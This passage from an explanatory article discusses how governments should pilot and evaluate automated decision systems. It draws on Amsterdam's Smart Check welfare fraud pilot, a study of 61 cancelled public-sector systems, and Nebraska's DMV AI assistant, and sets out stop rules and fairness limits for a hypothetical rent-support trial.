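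The first argument is right that a new system should be better than the one it replaces, but it does not show that the pilot should have continued. According to the journalists' figures, Smart Check sent more people to investigators without finding problems any more reliably. That was reason enough to stop, or at least to raise the threshold and start a new test. If the city's more favourable account is correct, the case for another trial was stronger, and demanding certainty was a poor reason to refuse one.

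De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but had not applied. The city has since taken a small step in that direction. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, it has used software since July 2025 to identify qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, and staff make the final decision. The software helps only people who have already applied, but a flag counts in the applicant's favour.

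### What cancelled systems can teach

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after a pilot of a few months, but many governments stop later. *Automating Public Services*, a study for the Data Justice Lab (Redden, Brand et al., 2022), identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Three ended during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after governments had begun to use them. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

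The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, so the counts add up to more than 61.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The government doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical reporting by journalists | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The government's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A critical review by a public body | 12 |

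Doubts about effectiveness came up more than twice as often as governments' own concerns about privacy or bias. Amsterdam's official reason for stopping was therefore less common than doubts about effectiveness, the reason the journalists' figures suggest.

The study cannot show how often automated systems fail, because it covers only systems that were cancelled. Nine cancellations would be a terrible record if governments had run 20 pilots, but a very good one if they had run 2,000. The figures also don't prove that pilots are bad at catching faults. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching public sources. A system that harms thousands of people attracts reporters and lawyers, while a pilot that a department drops after three months may leave no public trace. This search method probably also exaggerates the influence of journalists and campaigners.

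The study offers better evidence on what leads governments to stop systems already in use. Of the 31 systems they stopped at that stage, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and a government review or legal challenge ended 18. If a city doesn't decide what to do with a system when its pilot ends, a court may decide instead.

Some governments did better. The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and used the findings in deciding not to adopt the system. Redden and colleagues also recommend that anyone proposing a system explain publicly how they have dealt with the failures of similar ones. Anyone proposing a new fraud-detection system would now need to explain how they have dealt with the failures of Smart Check.

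### Settling the decision in advance

A city can avoid much of Amsterdam's trouble by defining success in writing before the pilot starts. For example, a hypothetical city might receive 8,000 applications for rent support a year and want software to choose which to investigate.

The city starts with a baseline. Over the previous year, its caseworkers flagged 10% of applications, and half of those flags were wrong, so they wrongly flagged 5% of all applicants. The city also needs these figures for each group it plans to compare. Amsterdam collected a baseline like this, which is how it learned that its caseworkers were biased too.

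The city next sets up a comparison group by randomly sending half of the applications to the software and half to caseworkers for a year. A new law or a rise in unemployment then affects both groups equally. The investigators should not know whether the software or a caseworker flagged a case, because they may look harder if they trust the source. If the software reduces wrongful flags from 5% to 3.5%, a trial with 4,000 applications in each group has about a 91% chance of detecting the improvement.

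The city also has to find out what the software misses, because counting only wrong flags would give a perfect score to software that flags nobody. Investigators should therefore check a small random sample of unflagged applications from each side. These checks burden people whom nobody suspects, so the city should keep them light, for example by asking for one document instead of visiting the applicant at home.

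The council then sets limits on how much error rates may differ between groups. It might decide that the wrongful flag rates for men and women may differ by no more than 2 percentage points. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women in the software's half of the trial, software that wrongly flags both at the same rate would very probably pass. For a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the same trial can reliably confirm only a limit of about 3 points. If the average rate is 3.5%, that limit would allow the software to wrongly flag the smaller group almost twice as often as everyone else. If the council finds this unacceptable, it has to pay for a longer trial or not use the software for these decisions.

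The budget should cover the full costs, including staff time. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but never gave the council an exact figure. If the system had achieved the projected saving of €2.4 million a year, it would have recovered this spending in less than three months. Such a forecast is of little use if the software finds problems no more reliably than caseworkers do. The city should also count the payment delays that needless investigations cause applicants, and consider how else it could spend the money. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting more staff for personal contact with residents.

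The stop rule has to work long before the final results are in. The city could pause the pilot if fewer than 40 of the software's first 100 flags turn out to be right. Software that was right half the time, as the caseworkers are, would trigger this rule only about 2% of the time, while software that was right 35% of the time would trigger it about 83% of the time. The city should also pause the pilot after a single serious event, such as staff withholding payments without a decision because of the software's flags. But it should not test for a gap between groups every month and stop at the first significant result, because repeated testing makes a false alarm much more likely.

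One named person outside the project team has to make the decision, since people who have worked on a system for years will want to improve it a little more. The city could also write down which results would lead it to expand, change or stop the pilot.

| Result after a year | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer wrongful flags, no more missed problems, and every group within its limit | Expand, and keep sending a sample of cases to caseworkers for comparison |
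| Fewer wrongful flags, but too little data on one group | Extend the trial once, for a fixed period |
| Too many flags because the threshold is too low | Change the threshold and test again on new applications |
| No improvement on the caseworkers | Stop |
| A group clearly outside its limit | Stop, and review the cases already affected |

When a city changes a system, it needs new evidence of how the system performs. Smart Check's reweighting looked successful on earlier applications, but the results were different in the live pilot. A new threshold would also require new evidence.

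Finally, the pilot needs an end date after which the software switches off unless the decider has approved its continued use. Amsterdam handled this well with Smart Check. The system's register entry gives September 2023 as the end date, and it was not screening new applicants while officials and politicians argued about the results.

### Expanding on lighter evidence

Nebraska's Department of Motor Vehicles tested a Tyler Technologies AI assistant that helps residents find state services. StateScoop's *After successful DMV pilot, Nebraska expands Tyler Technologies AI tools statewide* (2026) reported in September that the state had decided to expand its use of the company's AI tools. The department's deputy director, Mitch Greenwall, said the assistant had made more than 3,400 referrals to online services and helped reduce calls by 20% in some areas.

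These figures would not meet the requirements of the procedure above. A referral counts as a success even if it sends someone to the wrong page, and calls can fall because people have found an answer or because they have given up. Without a comparison group, a drop in calls in some areas could also have other causes, such as a better website or a quieter season.

An assistant that points people to a website needs less proof than one that sends investigators to their homes, and a resident who gets a useless answer can still phone the department. The state could still improve its evidence with little effort by having staff check 200 randomly chosen answers and count how many of the people the assistant refers complete their task online without calling afterwards. If the assistant later starts to process or refuse licence renewals, Nebraska would need a new pilot with a baseline and a comparison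 group.
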